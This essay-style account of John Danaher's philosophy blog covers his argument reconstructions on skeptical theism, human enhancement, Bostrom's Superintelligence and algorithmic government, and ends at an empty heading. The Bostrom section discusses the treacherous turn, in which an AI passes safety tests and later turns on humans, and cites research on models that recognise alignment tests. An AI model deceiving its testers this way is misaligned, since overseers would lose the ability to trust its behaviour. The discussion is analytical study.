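# John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions

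## How the blog began and how its posts are built, 2009 to 2012

Philosophical Disquisitions is a blog on philosophy, law and technology by John Danaher, a legal academic and philosopher at the University of Galway in Ireland. He has written it since about the end of 2009. In a typical post he takes one academic paper or book chapter, rewrites its argument as a short list of numbered claims, and then asks whether the claims are true and whether the last one follows from the rest. Philosophers often analyse one another's work this way, mostly in seminars, but Danaher published his analyses online several times a week.

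The blog was running by 10 December 2009, when Danaher posted *Consequentialism by Philip Pettit* (2009). In it he announced a plan to summarise each essay in *The Blackwell Companion to Ethics*, a large collection edited by the philosopher Peter Singer, starting with Pettit's. The post doesn't welcome readers to a new blog, so there may be an earlier one. It can't be much earlier, because Danaher wrote in September 2014 that he had been blogging for nearly five years. He posted *Realism by Michael Smith (Part 2)* (2009), the second half of a two-part post, on 12 December, and *Reasoning about God (Part 1)* (2009), the first in a long series on Nicholas Everitt's book *The Non-Existence of God*, on 14 December.

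Danaher wrote mostly about religion and ethics in the first weeks, but by the end of the month he had also begun three other series. One was on the economic analysis of law (the use of economists' tools to explain legal rules and disputes), another used a Sherlock Holmes story to examine what makes an explanation good, and the third was on Shakespeare's comedies. He introduced the Shakespeare series in *Comedy, Tragedy and Tragicomedy* (2009) as "purely an exercise in self-indulgence". A month later, he turned to the tragedies in *Macbeth and Time* (2010).

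Danaher based the law series on his notes from tutoring students in the philosophy of law, which he was doing for several hours a week. His own research was on criminal responsibility, the conditions under which the law may hold people to blame for what they do. He also had some practice at summarising articles. He told readers that as a new doctoral student he had made a rule to read and summarise three every day, though he often broke it.

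On 21 September 2014, Danaher counted over 650 posts, most around 2,000 words, and estimated that he spent 10 to 15 hours a week on the blog (*Can blogging be academically valuable?*). These figures imply more than a million words in total, two or three posts a week, and perhaps five hours per post.

John Wilkins, a philosopher of biology, recommended Danaher's blog on his own blog, Evolving Thoughts, in *A really good philosophy blog* (2010). The post appeared on 22 January 2010, about six weeks after Danaher's blog began. Wilkins found Danaher "accurate, fair and insightful" on material he knew, and inferred that the rest would be as good. This is one reader's judgement, but he knew enough to check some of the summaries.

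### Premises, series and schemes

A premise is a claim that someone offers in support of another claim, the conclusion. On Christmas Eve 2009 Danaher explained the idea with a decision about ice-cream, which goes roughly like this:

- (P1) I want an ice-cream.
- (P2) The ice-cream man will hand one over if I pay him.
- (C1) So I should pay him.

One can object to the argument by denying a premise (perhaps the van is empty) or by granting both premises and denying that the conclusion follows. Here it doesn't quite follow, since a person may want an ice-cream but want to keep the money more.

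Academic authors seldom write like this. They spread an argument over twenty pages and leave some of it unstated. Reconstruction means restating such an argument as numbered premises that lead to a conclusion. Danaher's posts on Graham Oppy, an Australian philosopher of religion, show what it can do. Oppy had collected moral arguments for the existence of God, and from 26 to 30 January 2010 Philosophical Disquisitions carried one of them a day. The sixth argument on Oppy's list starts from the supposed costs of losing religion:

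- (P1) As belief in God has declined, social evils such as divorce and murder have risen.
- (C1) So the decline in belief caused the rise.
- (C2) So everyone should return to belief in God.
- (P2) Nobody can have an obligation to believe something false.
- (C3) So God exists.

Written as a list, the argument has three conclusions and only two premises, which was enough to make Danaher suspicious. Oppy doubted (P1) because unbelief used to be dangerous to admit, so it may only seem to have grown. Danaher granted (P1) for the sake of argument and pointed out that (C1) still doesn't follow, since larger populations and bigger cities could explain the same facts. He thought the jump to (C3) was the worst. Reconstructing an argument as a list can drop qualifications its author needed, but it exposes gaps that readers might miss in a newspaper column.

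Most papers contain too much for one post, so Danaher covered them in series. He first published a nearly empty index post, then added links to it as he finished each part. Every part opened with a line that named the series and pointed back to the index, which helped readers who arrived at a later part from a search engine. On 27 January 2010 he added a table of contents for the whole blog.

Danaher also said in his index posts where his material came from. In the *David Hume on Religion Index* (2010), he told readers that he would rely on an article by J. C. A. Gaskin in the *Cambridge Companion to Hume* and follow Gaskin's order, so they were reading Danaher's account of Gaskin's account of Hume. He had also warned readers in December 2009, after raising an objection to the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga, that he knew Plantinga's view only through Everitt's summary and that Plantinga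 might have dealt with the point in the original papers.

On 30 and 31 March 2010, Danaher posted handouts on Philosophical Disquisitions that he had once prepared on the work of Douglas Walton, a Canadian theorist of argument. Walton studied what he called presumptive arguments, which make a conclusion reasonable to accept until something overturns it. Many everyday arguments were never meant as proofs, and testing them for strict validity misses what is good or bad about them. The handouts cover thirteen argument schemes, including the appeal to expert opinion, the argument from analogy, the slippery slope and two sorts of personal attack. For each scheme, Danaher set out the abstract form, an example and a set of critical questions that a listener should ask before accepting an argument of that form. Walton's questions for an appeal to expert opinion include whether the person is an expert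 in the field at issue and whether other experts agree. The step from (P1) to (C1) in the argument about lost religion uses another of the thirteen schemes, the argument from correlation to cause, for which a listener should ask whether some third thing drove both trends.

Two weeks before the handouts, on 15 March 2010, Danaher had started to draw his reconstructions as argument maps. An argument map is a diagram that shows which claims support or attack which others. He took the system from logic textbooks and explained its conventions at the foot of the post:

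- A number in a circle stands for each premise or conclusion on the list.
- A plain arrow runs from a premise to the conclusion it supports.
- An arrow with a line through it marks an attack.
- A plus sign joins linked premises, which support or attack a claim only when taken together.
- Where there is no plus sign, each premise does its work alone.

He also varied the textbook system a little to make his maps look better. His main change was to how he drew independent premises, each of which has its own arrow in a standard map. Danaher complained that in a big argument this leaves "arrows all over the place", so he sometimes drew a line under a group of independent premises and ran a single arrow from the line. This makes the maps tidier, but the group now looks much like a linked set, and only the missing plus signs distinguish the two. The difference matters when someone objects to a premise,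 because refuting one premise defeats a whole linked set but leaves the rest of an independent group standing.

### The posts on Maitzen and skeptical theism

Danaher brought in the maps for an argument about skeptical theism, the view that humans know too little about good and evil to say that God has no reason to permit a given evil. Stephen Maitzen, a philosopher at Acadia University in Canada, had argued in papers of 2007 and 2009 that this view damages ordinary moral reasoning. Danaher later compared some arguments about AI risk with skeptical theism.

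Skeptical theism is a response to the problem of evil, which Danaher introduced with a case taken from Maitzen. In 1982 Charles Rothenberg, who had lost a custody dispute, set fire to his sleeping six-year-old son, David, who survived with burns over 90 per cent of his body. The argument is that a perfectly good God would allow such a thing only if it produced some greater good, and nobody can find one, so God probably does not exist. Some believers reply by proposing a good, such as the value of free will, the growth of the family's character, or the attention that the crime drew to child abuse. Danaher answered that God, too, has a duty not to treat a child as a means to an end. Skeptical theists, rather than proposing a good, deny that anyone is in a position to say that none exists.

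Danaher borrowed three premises from Michael Bergmann, who defends the view, and drew a conclusion from them. By this point in the series his numbering had reached eleven. In slightly plainer words than his:

- (11) People have no good reason to think that the possible goods they know of represent all the possible goods.
- (12) They have no good reason to think so about possible evils either.
- (13) Nor have they good reason to think so about the connections between possible goods and the evils one must permit to get them.
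- (14) So God may have good moral reasons for allowing suffering.

This much holds, since (14) is only the modest claim that, for all anyone knows, such reasons exist. In Bergmann's version, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, the doubt is whether the known goods are *representative*, as a fair sample is. A gardener who has grown many kinds of hot pepper, and never seen one flower in early spring, can generalise to kinds they haven't grown, but a gardener who has grown only habaneros can't. Danaher's phrasing can suggest that the doubt is whether the list of known goods is complete. Hardly anyone thinks it is, and skeptical theists don't need to argue that it isn't.

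Now the argument turns against them. Two friends are out fishing when a gust of wind knocks one into the water. He can't swim. The other is a strong swimmer, trained in life-saving, and the rescue would be easy. Almost everyone would agree that she has to try. According to Maitzen, and to Oppy and Michael Almeida before him, a skeptical theist is in no position to agree:

- (15) People often meet with suffering and must decide whether to intervene, while accepting that their knowledge of morality is imperfect.
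- (16) So people can never have an obligation to intervene to prevent suffering.

Danaher marked (16) as following from (14) and (15), but it doesn't follow from those premises alone. They concern what people know, and the conclusion concerns what people are obliged to do. A swimmer who is unsure whether she ought to dive in may still be obliged to. The argument needs another premise, something like the claim that nobody is obliged to prevent suffering while they cannot rule out a good reason for letting it continue. Many critics argue only for a weaker conclusion than (16), which is still bad enough in the case of the man in the water. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the corresponding objection is that skeptical theists cannot reasonably believe, all things considered, that they ought to do this or that.

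Danaher next gave the skeptical theist three replies, (17) to (19), and an answer to each.

Reply (17) is that the argument assumes consequentialism, the theory that an act's results make it right or wrong. Someone who believes in a plain duty of rescue doesn't need to predict all the consequences. Danaher answered in (20) that the skeptical theists had assumed consequentialism first, because they excused God by appealing to a greater good. This is the weakest of his answers. Nearly everyone, including people who believe in strict duties, weighs evils against the goods they make possible, both in law and in daily life. A view about what God may permit also doesn't settle what a swimmer owes her friend.

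Daniel Howard-Snyder developed a fuller defence from the same idea in papers of 2009 and 2014. He argued that on some moral theories, people mostly can't know the facts that determine their obligations. One example is the kind of consequentialism that demands the best possible outcome, since nobody can trace all the effects of an act. Anyone who holds such a theory should already be in doubt about their obligations, whatever they think of (11) to (13). On other theories, people can know the relevant facts, and skeptical theism doesn't change that. So skeptical theism doesn't create the doubt in either case. A critic will want to challenge the claim about the other theories. Virtuous people consider the consequences of their acts, and a Kantian who asks what would happen if everybody acted on a certain rule also has to know something about outcomes, so skeptical theism may still create doubt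 on these theories. Even so, Howard-Snyder's dilemma is a better reply than the one Danaher attributed to the skeptical theist, and (20) does not answer it.

Reply (18) is that people still have obligations when they are uncertain. Danaher countered it with (21), a story of Maitzen's. An armed tribesman walks into a jungle field hospital and finds a stranger about to cut open his wife, who lies motionless on a table. He has heard that western medicine can cure terrible illnesses by strange procedures. Nobody would blame him for stopping the surgeon, but Maitzen thinks he has no obligation to, given what he has heard. That seems right about the tribesman, and the story is the closest Danaher came to defending the missing premise.

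It is less clear that the skeptical theist is in the tribesman's position. The tribesman has heard reports that this kind of thing does good, whereas the swimmer has heard nothing in favour of drowning, and (11) to (13) only remove a ground for confidence without adding any evidence. If she also believes in God, she is closer to the tribesman, because she thinks there is a good reason for every evil, including this one. So (21) is a bigger problem for believers than for skeptical theism itself, which an atheist can accept. Believers also have an answer. The philosopher Anderson argued in 2012 that the good may depend on God's *permitting* an evil rather than on the evil itself. A parent who lets a child skip homework risks a bad mark so that the child can learn responsibility, but the bad mark itself does no good. If God's reasons are like that, the swimmer can dive in without preventing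 the good.

Reply (19) is that God's commands tell people at least some of what they must do. Bergmann and Michael Rea had defended a reply of this sort in 2005. Danaher had three answers, all from Maitzen, and they are the strongest in the set:

- (22) People are not good at telling which commands are God's. Jews find a command to circumcise in Genesis 17:10, while Christians say that it isn't one or that it has lapsed.
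- (23) People obey selectively. They keep the love of neighbours and drop the rules about shellfish, and the sorting calls for the very grasp of value that skeptical theists say is lacking.
- (24) The commands give little guidance in a particular case. "Love thy neighbour as thyself" is no help to a man who hates himself and has been planning his own death by drowning.

These are independent, so a believer has to meet all three, and (23) is the hardest. Someone who sets aside a command because she can't see why God would give it is reasoning in the same way as an atheist who can't see a reason for what happened to David Rothenberg.

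Danaher concluded that a skeptical theist "must be a moral nihilist", but his argument didn't show that. Even (16) covers only the duty to prevent suffering, and the steps that hold up give reason only to doubt that we have that duty.

Four days later he began on another of Maitzen's papers, *Ordinary Morality Implies Atheism*. Maitzen explained in the comments how much he had meant to prove, and Danaher worked the explanation into the post. Danaher drew on his own field, law, to show that ordinary morality recognises duties to intervene. He cited *Stone and Dobinson*, a 1977 English case in which a couple were found guilty of manslaughter because they had not sought help for an anorexic woman who lived with them.

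### What argument mapping does, and for whom

Under Danaher's rules, a map of the argument against skeptical theism has a plus sign between (14) and (15) and one plain arrow from the pair to (16). A reader can see that the two premises are meant to work together but can't tell from the map whether they do, because the arrow into (16) looks as sound as the arrow into (14).

There is some evidence that argument mapping improves reasoning, at least for the people who draw the maps. In Blair's *Studies in Critical Thinking* (2021), Martin Davies, Ashley Barnett and Tim van Gelder put the gain from intensive mapping courses at around 0.8 of a standard deviation on critical thinking tests, more than twice the typical gain from a standard critical thinking course. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would lift an average student above nearly four-fifths of the original group. The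 figure comes from van Gelder's own 2015 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier studies, and all three teach by this method, so they are not neutral judges. The studies tested university students and intelligence analysts before and after training. Some had comparison groups, while others compared the gains with benchmarks from other meta-analyses, which is a weaker test.

These students practised by building maps in software that let them move claims about and try out different structures. The exercises became harder as they went on, and a teacher corrected their work. The software does not check whether an argument is valid, so the students had to do that themselves. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder believe that looking at a well-made map also helps, because people take in words and pictures together more easily than words alone and because a diagram reduces the load on memory. But the figure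 of 0.8 comes from courses full of practice, so it does not estimate what a person gains from looking at a map that somebody else has drawn.

Visitors to Philosophical Disquisitions are in that position, and Danaher's maps are harder to read than most. Each box in the classroom software holds a whole sentence, but his circles hold only numbers, so the reader has to keep going back to the list. Danaher, who made the maps, got the practice. He wrote in *Can blogging be academically valuable?* that he didn't think he had really understood the arguments in his own research before he started the blog, and that he saw how they were built and where they went wrong only when he tried to explain them to other people.

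## Series on human enhancement and superintelligence, 2012 to 2015

In 2013 and 2014 Danaher examined several arguments against enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities beyond their normal range. Nicholas Agar, a New Zealand philosopher whose work he discussed, replied publicly, so readers could see what Agar thought of Danaher's reconstruction of his argument.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

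In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar accepts modest enhancements, which stay within the human range or go slightly past it, but warns against radical ones that would take people far outside it. Danaher began a series on the book on 11 April 2014 with *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* and finished it with a fifth post on 24 April.

One of Agar's arguments concerns autobiographical memory, a person's memory of their own life. The brain stores only outlines of events, and people fill them in using what they now know and care about. Ronald Reagan was said to have forgotten in his last years that he had been president. Agar guesses that the outlines survived, but that Reagan had lost the background knowledge he needed to fill them in. Radical enhancement might have a similar effect by changing what a person finds important. Danaher had cycled 120 kilometres on the morning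 he wrote about this and was pleased with himself, but a vastly stronger future self might not think the ride worth remembering.

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, or IEET, a think tank, also carried the post with Danaher's reconstruction. Shortened a little, it runs:

- (4) People's autobiographical memories are integral to their identities.
- (5) People draw on many background cognitive resources to reconstruct those memories.
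- (6) Radical enhancement will change those resources so much that people may no longer be able, or rather willing, to reconstruct the memories.
- (7) So radical enhancement will undermine people's identities.

This is stronger than what Agar claims. Earlier in the post, Danaher explains that Agar thinks only that radical enhancement *could* threaten identity, and that a prudent person would avoid the risk. The "may" in (6) doesn't support the "will" in (7). The shift from "able" to "willing" also matters, because a man who never bothers to think about his wedding hasn't lost the ability to remember it.

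Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and his colleague Toby Ord answered this sort of caution by comparing enhancement to growing up. Children lose interest in hide-and-seek as they grow up, and few adults regret it. Bostrom and Ord asked why, if growing up once is good, we shouldn't do it again. Agar replied by defining adulthood as the stage at which a person has the capacities to settle on final plans for their life. A child's plans are provisional because the later adult may overrule them. An adult who expects radical enhancement is in the same position, but without posthuman parents to help. If each enhanced self wants further enhancement, the person never reaches adulthood in Agar's sense.

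Danaher closed the series, in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), with six criticisms that he called "disjointed and off-the-cuff". Agar replied six days later, on 30 April, in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014). He gave ground on some points and held it on others:

- **Authority.** Danaher couldn't tell whether adulthood depended on capacities or on authority over one's plans, and doubted that one stage of a life has authority over another. Agar answered that the capacities come first and give rise to the authority. But he added that people who don't expect to become posthuman can ignore what a posthuman would think of their marriage or their love of Jane Austen.
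- **Children born posthuman.** Danaher pointed out that they would never go through a second childhood. Agar agreed, and said that there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman. He still thought it reasonable to prefer human children.
- **Death.** Danaher suggested that radical enhancement might be the only way to avoid dying. Agar accepted that a person may take one risk to escape a greater one, as when a driver jumps from a car that is heading for a cliff. He also said that his argument gave no grounds for rejecting radical life extension.
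- **Gradual change.** Danaher asked why people couldn't become posthuman in small steps, with each stage closely linked to the last. Agar rejected this, because dementia is no better for coming on slowly.

The comparison with dementia doesn't meet Danaher's point. Everyone agrees that dementia is bad, however slowly it comes, but Danaher was asking whether a slow change would break a person's identity at all. Agar can say that people would lose things they value, such as human ways of loving their families, whether or not the change was gradual. That is a respectable position, but it hardly needs the argument from memory. Agar also left two criticisms alone. Danaher had complained that the definition of adulthood stacked the deck against enhancement, and had observed that once one person became posthuman, the rest would have a guide. (The first person would still have to manage without one.)

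Agar thinks that people care more about Garry Kasparov's chess than about the computer Deep Blue's because they can imagine, more or less accurately, thinking as Kasparov does. Earlier in the series, in *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), Danaher had conceded the point about chess but not about superhuman marathons. He could imagine sprinting and running for a very long time, and saw no difficulty in combining them. He also objected that Agar had explained what interests people but had not shown what they ought to value.

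### From posts to a paper on hyperagency

Agar and Michael Hauskeller, another critic of enhancement whom Danaher had met through the blog, later gave Danaher comments on draft papers. By then Danaher had turned one set of posts into an article, *Hyperagency and the Good Life*, which *Neuroethics* published in 2013. He wrote in *Can blogging be academically valuable?* that he had first blogged about the work of every main author discussed in the article.

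Hyperagency is a state in which people can control and alter almost everything that makes them the agents they are, including their beliefs, desires and moods. Danaher noticed that several critics feared it for different reasons, and that their arguments had the same form:

- (1) The enhancement project will lead people to believe in, pursue or attain hyperagency.
- (2) If they do, certain bad consequences will follow.
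- (3) Any activity with those consequences should stop, or at least needs a rethink.
- (4) So the enhancement project should stop, or needs a rethink.

Danaher could then write a separate version of (2) for each critic. David Owens feared that people would have no fixed points from which to make decisions. Saskia Nagel feared that they would have too many choices and feel more regret and guilt. Hauskeller thought that people who were always chasing something better would stop valuing what they had. Danaher added a fourth version, based on Thomas Nagel's work on the absurdity of life.

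Owens imagined a "Pharmacy of the Future". A customer goes in because he suspects, without good reason, that his partner is cheating on him. The pharmacist offers him Credon, which would strengthen his trust. But Libermine would stop him from minding infidelity, and Solox would remove his desire for a serious relationship. Owens thought the customer would no longer have any basis for choosing.

Danaher had given two replies in *Is human enhancement disenchanting? (Part Two)* (February 2013), and he used both again in the article. The first was that if someone told him about a drug that would make him crave chocolate milk, he wouldn't become confused, because he wouldn't want it. The second was that moral standards would stay fixed even if nothing in a person's character did.

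Neither reply fully addresses the pharmacy example. The chocolate milk example is easy because Danaher has no desire at stake. The pharmacy customer wants to keep his partner and stop worrying, and perhaps he would also rather not deceive himself. Moral standards rule out murder, but they probably don't tell him whether to trust his partner, stop minding or live alone.

In *Nagel on the Burden of Enhancement (Part One)* (2013), Danaher found Saskia Nagel's version of the argument more persuasive because she supported it with psychology, including Barry Schwartz's research, which suggests that having many options can leave people stuck and unhappy. Danaher countered with a 2010 meta-analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues, which found almost no average effect across 50 studies, although the results varied more than chance would explain. Time pressure seemed to make the problem worse and sorting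 the options into categories seemed to help, so a sensible pharmacist might avoid it. Danaher thought Nagel's worry about guilt was more credible. For example, a pilot who refused a drug that would have made a crash less likely might be held liable if she crashed.

Danaher had also covered Hauskeller's argument in a post on the IEET site. He treated their disagreement as a draw, saying that they were both "armchair psychologising" and that this was enough to defuse the objection. This shows that Hauskeller hadn't proved his case, but the danger Hauskeller described might still be real.

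When a reviewer questioned how speculative this was, Danaher pointed to the positive case at the end of the article. On Aaron Smuts's theory, a life is meaningful to the extent that the person causes objective good, such as curing disease or making great art. Weakness of will often makes this harder, and enhancement could reduce that weakness. Danaher rejected the possible objection that the struggle is part of what gives such a life its meaning. He argued that Bill Gates couldn't make his life more meaningful by losing his fortune and earning it back before giving it to charity.

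### Bostrom's argument for doom

On 27 July 2014 Danaher began writing about Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is an artificial agent far more capable than any human at reaching its goals, and Bostrom feared that one might wipe out humanity. In the index post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (0)* (2014), Danaher said he had not read the whole book and was more interested in understanding it than in criticising it. He followed the index with six parts, ending with *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) on 18 August. An online reading group later listed that part in *Superintelligence 14* as his final post on the book so far.

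Danaher started with the orthogonality thesis in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill in finding the means to an end. In this sense, a person who wants above all to count every blade of grass can be highly intelligent, and so can a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, such as a machine whose final goal is to make itself stupider.

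Danaher considered an objection from motivating beliefs. Suppose there are moral facts, and that anyone who comes to believe one will want to act on it. If more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, then a superintelligence would come to have moral goals, and it couldn't have just any goal after all. David Hume would have denied that a belief can motivate anyone by itself. Bostrom preferred not to depend on Hume, and made three other replies:

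- A final goal might be strong enough to override the effect of moral beliefs. Danaher expected a firm believer in moral facts to say that moral beliefs would do the overriding.
- An agent might be very good at getting what it wants without acquiring the relevant true beliefs. Danaher thought this was hard to defeat, even though human designers would presumably try to build machines that form true beliefs.
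- A superintelligence might have nothing that works like a human belief or desire. Danaher found this hard to imagine but allowed that it was possible.

Danaher was inclined to accept some version of the objection, but he knew that good philosophers rejected both of its assumptions. Since a mistake could be disastrous, he concluded that people should probably proceed "as if" the thesis were true. This is sensible advice about caution, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would have bad goals. It also depends on taking a mere possibility seriously because the stakes are high, a habit Danaher questioned the following year.

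He then reconstructed Bostrom's case for doom, which in slightly shorter form is:

- (1) The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over all other intelligences.
- (2) It could have more or less any final goal.
- (3) Whatever its final goal, it would probably pursue some things that are useful for most goals, including more and more resources.
- (4) So it could have the power to shape the future of life on Earth, goals quite unlike human ones, and a reason to acquire resources without limit.
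- (5) Human beings consist of useful resources and depend on many others.
- (6) So the first superintelligence could have the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

The steps fit together well enough, but they describe what could happen, and (6) doesn't come with a probability. Danaher called the argument highly speculative. He also pointed out that someone could accept every premise and still reject (6), on the ground that engineers would catch the problem first:

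- (7) Engineers could test an AI rigorously in a closed environment, and release it only if it proved safe.
- (8) An AI can seem harmless throughout its development and testing, and then turn on humans once it is strong enough.

Danaher called (7) the safety test objection. Bostrom's answer, (8), is the treacherous turn. Danaher said he had changed Bostrom's definition somewhat, but he thought the change did it little harm. Bostrom argued that an unfriendly AI has as much reason as a friendly one to behave well under test, so good behaviour doesn't distinguish them. A pool hustler uses the same trick when he loses a few games on purpose before the big bet. Bostrom also allowed for a turn without pretence, in which an AI happens on a harmful way to reach its goal.

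Danaher was bothered that, if (8) is right, no amount of evidence could rule out a hostile AI. One might even exist already and be keeping quiet. He expected Bostrom, who likes to reason with probabilities, to say that a long record of good behaviour makes treachery very unlikely, but he couldn't find this in the chapter.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 new AIs are hostile, and every friendly one passes the safety test. If 20 per cent of the hostile AIs also pass, 900 friendly and 20 hostile AIs get through. The chance that an AI which passed is hostile is then about 2.2 per cent, down from 10 per cent before the test. But if 95 per cent of the hostile AIs pass, 95 of them get through, and the chance is still about 9.5 per cent.

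Neither test can rule out hostility, because a hostile AI can sometimes pass either one. Most evidence has this limit, so it isn't a special problem for Bostrom's view. In the second case, though, passing the test barely changes the odds that the AI is hostile. Repeating the test may not help either, since an AI that can fool the engineers once can probably do it again. A long record of good behaviour is therefore reassuring only if hostile AIs are bad at pretending.

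In his last post in the series, Danaher considered whether engineers could instead give an AI good goals from the start. They could write rules for it, confine it to a narrow task, or give it a procedure for working out what humans would want. He saw problems with each. For example, a robot ordered never to let a human come to harm might put everyone in a coma. Engineers could also enhance a human's intelligence, but Danaher thought this might go well with someone like Florence Nightingale and very badly with someone like Hitler.

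### AI doomsayers and skeptical theists

On 15 April 2015, Danaher announced a forthcoming article on Bostrom's book in *New Paper* (2015). The article, *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, appeared that August in *Minds and Machines*. In it he connected the treacherous turn with skeptical theism, the appeal to human ignorance of God's reasons that he had examined on the blog in 2010. He thanked Stephen Maitzen, whose arguments he had also mapped that year, for conversations about it.

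The two positions match step by step:

| | Skeptical theist | AI doomsayer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | God exists. | A superintelligence could destroy humanity. |
| Evidence against it | Some suffering seems to serve no greater good. | An AI seems benevolent in test after test. |
| What critics infer | It probably serves none. | The AI probably is benevolent. |
| Why the believer rejects this | Humans can't tell what reasons God might have. | Humans can't see through an agent that plans so far ahead. |

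Danaher admitted some differences. God is supposed to be the most powerful being possible and to have made everything, whereas a superintelligence would only be very powerful. The skeptical theist doubts that apparent evils are evil on balance, while Bostrom doubts that an AI's apparent kindness is genuine.

Critics of skeptical theism say it leads to moral paralysis. Danaher thought the idea of the treacherous turn might lead to a similar paralysis, but only in dealings with AI. An AI could "play dumb" as well as pretend to be friendly, so for all anyone knew, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson was already biding its time.

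Danaher saw two ways to respond to this. The first is to treat it as a reductio, an argument that refutes a view by showing that it leads to absurdity. People rely on past experience with machines all the time, usually with good results. Hume showed that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, yet nobody lives by that doubt, and perhaps engineers should ignore Bostrom's doubt too. The second is to accept the consequences. If the treacherous turn is a serious possibility, people should worry even more than Bostrom does, and should probably shut down all AI research. Danaher noted that the comparison with God somewhat supports the second response, because everything in the world is evidence about its creator, while engineers see an AI only in a few contrived settings. He declined to choose between the two, and said that people in the debate needed to decide how seriously to take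 a mere possibility.

Bostrom's best reply is that he has a specific reason to distrust the evidence, not a general doubt about learning from experience. A health inspector whose visit was announced has a similar reason to distrust a clean kitchen, since the owner of a dirty restaurant would have cleaned it that morning. She can come back unannounced. Skeptical theists say only that the goods people know of may be a poor sample of all the goods there are, and they don't need to suppose that anyone has manipulated the evidence.

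This reply also limits the suspicion to AIs that can recognise a test and plan around it, and there was never much reason to think Watson could. Danaher could say that a machine hiding its abilities would look just like Watson. But an AI will probably be able to deceive people clumsily before it can deceive them well, and engineers can watch for the clumsy attempts. Bostrom allows that there may be a period before an AI realises it needs to deceive, although he thinks it might be brief.

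Researchers can now study part of this directly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that AI models often showed in their written reasoning that they recognised a test of their alignment, and that they acted covertly less often when they did.

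## Law, government by algorithm and the step from post to paper, 2013 to 2016

In 2014 Danaher also wrote about much simpler systems than those Bostrom discussed, such as the programs that help tax authorities choose whom to audit. He made one argument about them in a January 2014 blog post and developed it into a journal paper two years later.

### Morozov's barbed wire

Danaher started from *The Real Privacy Problem* (2013), an essay in MIT Technology Review by Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics. The Italian government was already comparing people's spending with their declared income to find likely tax cheats, and Morozov expected much more of this. He thought phones would warn people off unhealthy or foolish acts without explaining what was wrong with them, and officials would solve public problems without having to justify themselves to citizens. He called the result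 "invisible barbed wire" because people would believe they could go anywhere and wouldn't notice the restrictions.

Danaher discussed the essay in *Rule by Algorithm? Big Data and the Threat of Algocracy*, a post that later won a prize from the IEET. He remarked that not everyone writes "in the style of an analytic philosopher", and then rewrote Morozov in that style. He began by asking what gives a government the right to make rules for people, and sorted the answers into three:

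- Instrumentalists think that rules are legitimate if, and only if, they achieve good outcomes.
- Proceduralists think that legitimacy comes from how a government reaches its decisions, for instance whether the people affected can understand the process and have a say.
- Pluralists want some combination of fair procedures and good outcomes.

The political philosopher David Estlund had seen a danger in the first view. If only outcomes matter, and some people know better than others how to achieve them, then it seems those people should rule. Rule by those who know best is called epistocracy. Danaher thought it an unwelcome conclusion, because it treats citizens as recipients of benefits who have no part in shaping their own lives. He took Morozov to be making the same complaint about algorithms that Estlund had made about experts. As the IEET copy of the post has it, with the wording slightly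 simplified, the argument runs:

- (1) A democratic government is legitimate only if its decision-making procedures protect freedom and autonomy, and if individuals can take part in those procedures and understand them.
- (2) Reliance on data-mining algorithms undermines freedom and autonomy, and prevents people from taking part in the procedures and understanding them.
- (3) So reliance on data-mining algorithms is a threat to democratic governance.

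Danaher thought (1) was reasonably sound, but only if all else is equal. A supporter of government by algorithm could say that lower crime or better health is worth some loss of participation. Morozov would then have to show that participation and freedom matter more than those gains, or that it is wrong to trade them away at all. Danaher thought Morozov could probably show the first.

Danaher had more trouble with (2). Most people clearly don't understand the algorithms that affect them, but he wasn't sure this was inevitable, and he admitted that he didn't know much about how programmers write them. He also thought (2) looked false for people who track their own sleep, diet and exercise, because mining this data seems to give them control over their lives. Morozov answered that governments and companies would dominate the use of the technology, and Danaher agreed that this seemed to be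 happening.

Morozov wanted citizens to make the problem political and "sabotage the system", perhaps by refusing to track themselves. Danaher found this refreshing but too idealistic, because if capitalism and bureaucracy are as strong as Morozov believes, a few people leaving their fitness bands at home won't stop them.

### What the list left out

The reconstruction separates two claims that Morozov combines, one about values and one about facts. A reader can agree that the barbed wire would be bad and still ask whether anyone is building it. Premise (1) concerns the procedures by which a democracy makes decisions, but many of Morozov's examples are apps and insurance schemes. These may make people more passive, but the argument needs another step to show that passive customers make a government illegitimate.

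But (1) to (3) leave out privacy, the subject of Morozov's essay. Morozov took the idea that privacy is a means to democracy from Spiros Simitis, a German data protection commissioner who lectured on the subject in 1985. On this account, people need some privacy to form their own views and live in their own way, but with too much of it, citizens know nothing about one another and can't debate public questions or decide when to "fire the technocrats". Danaher's post mentions privacy mostly as something other reformers wrongly concentrate on.

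The list also omits an argument about fairness. Morozov pointed out that once enough people share their fitness data for an insurance discount, those who refuse, some of them poor, will look as if they have something to hide and will pay more. This objection doesn't depend on (2), since it would hold even if every customer understood exactly how the insurer set its prices.

Morozov had quoted the legal scholar Tal Zarsky on software that selects people using thousands of variables, so that an official could say only that the algorithm had picked them out. That supports (2) for some systems. But Morozov also treated the choice between explicable and inexplicable systems as a policy decision, which suggests that Danaher was right to question whether incomprehension was inevitable.

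Danaher's method works best on a paper with one main argument. Morozov had several, and he was at least as worried that citizens would stop asking questions as he was about software that nobody understands. A reader who knew only the list would think the software was his main complaint.

### Zarsky on transparency and bias

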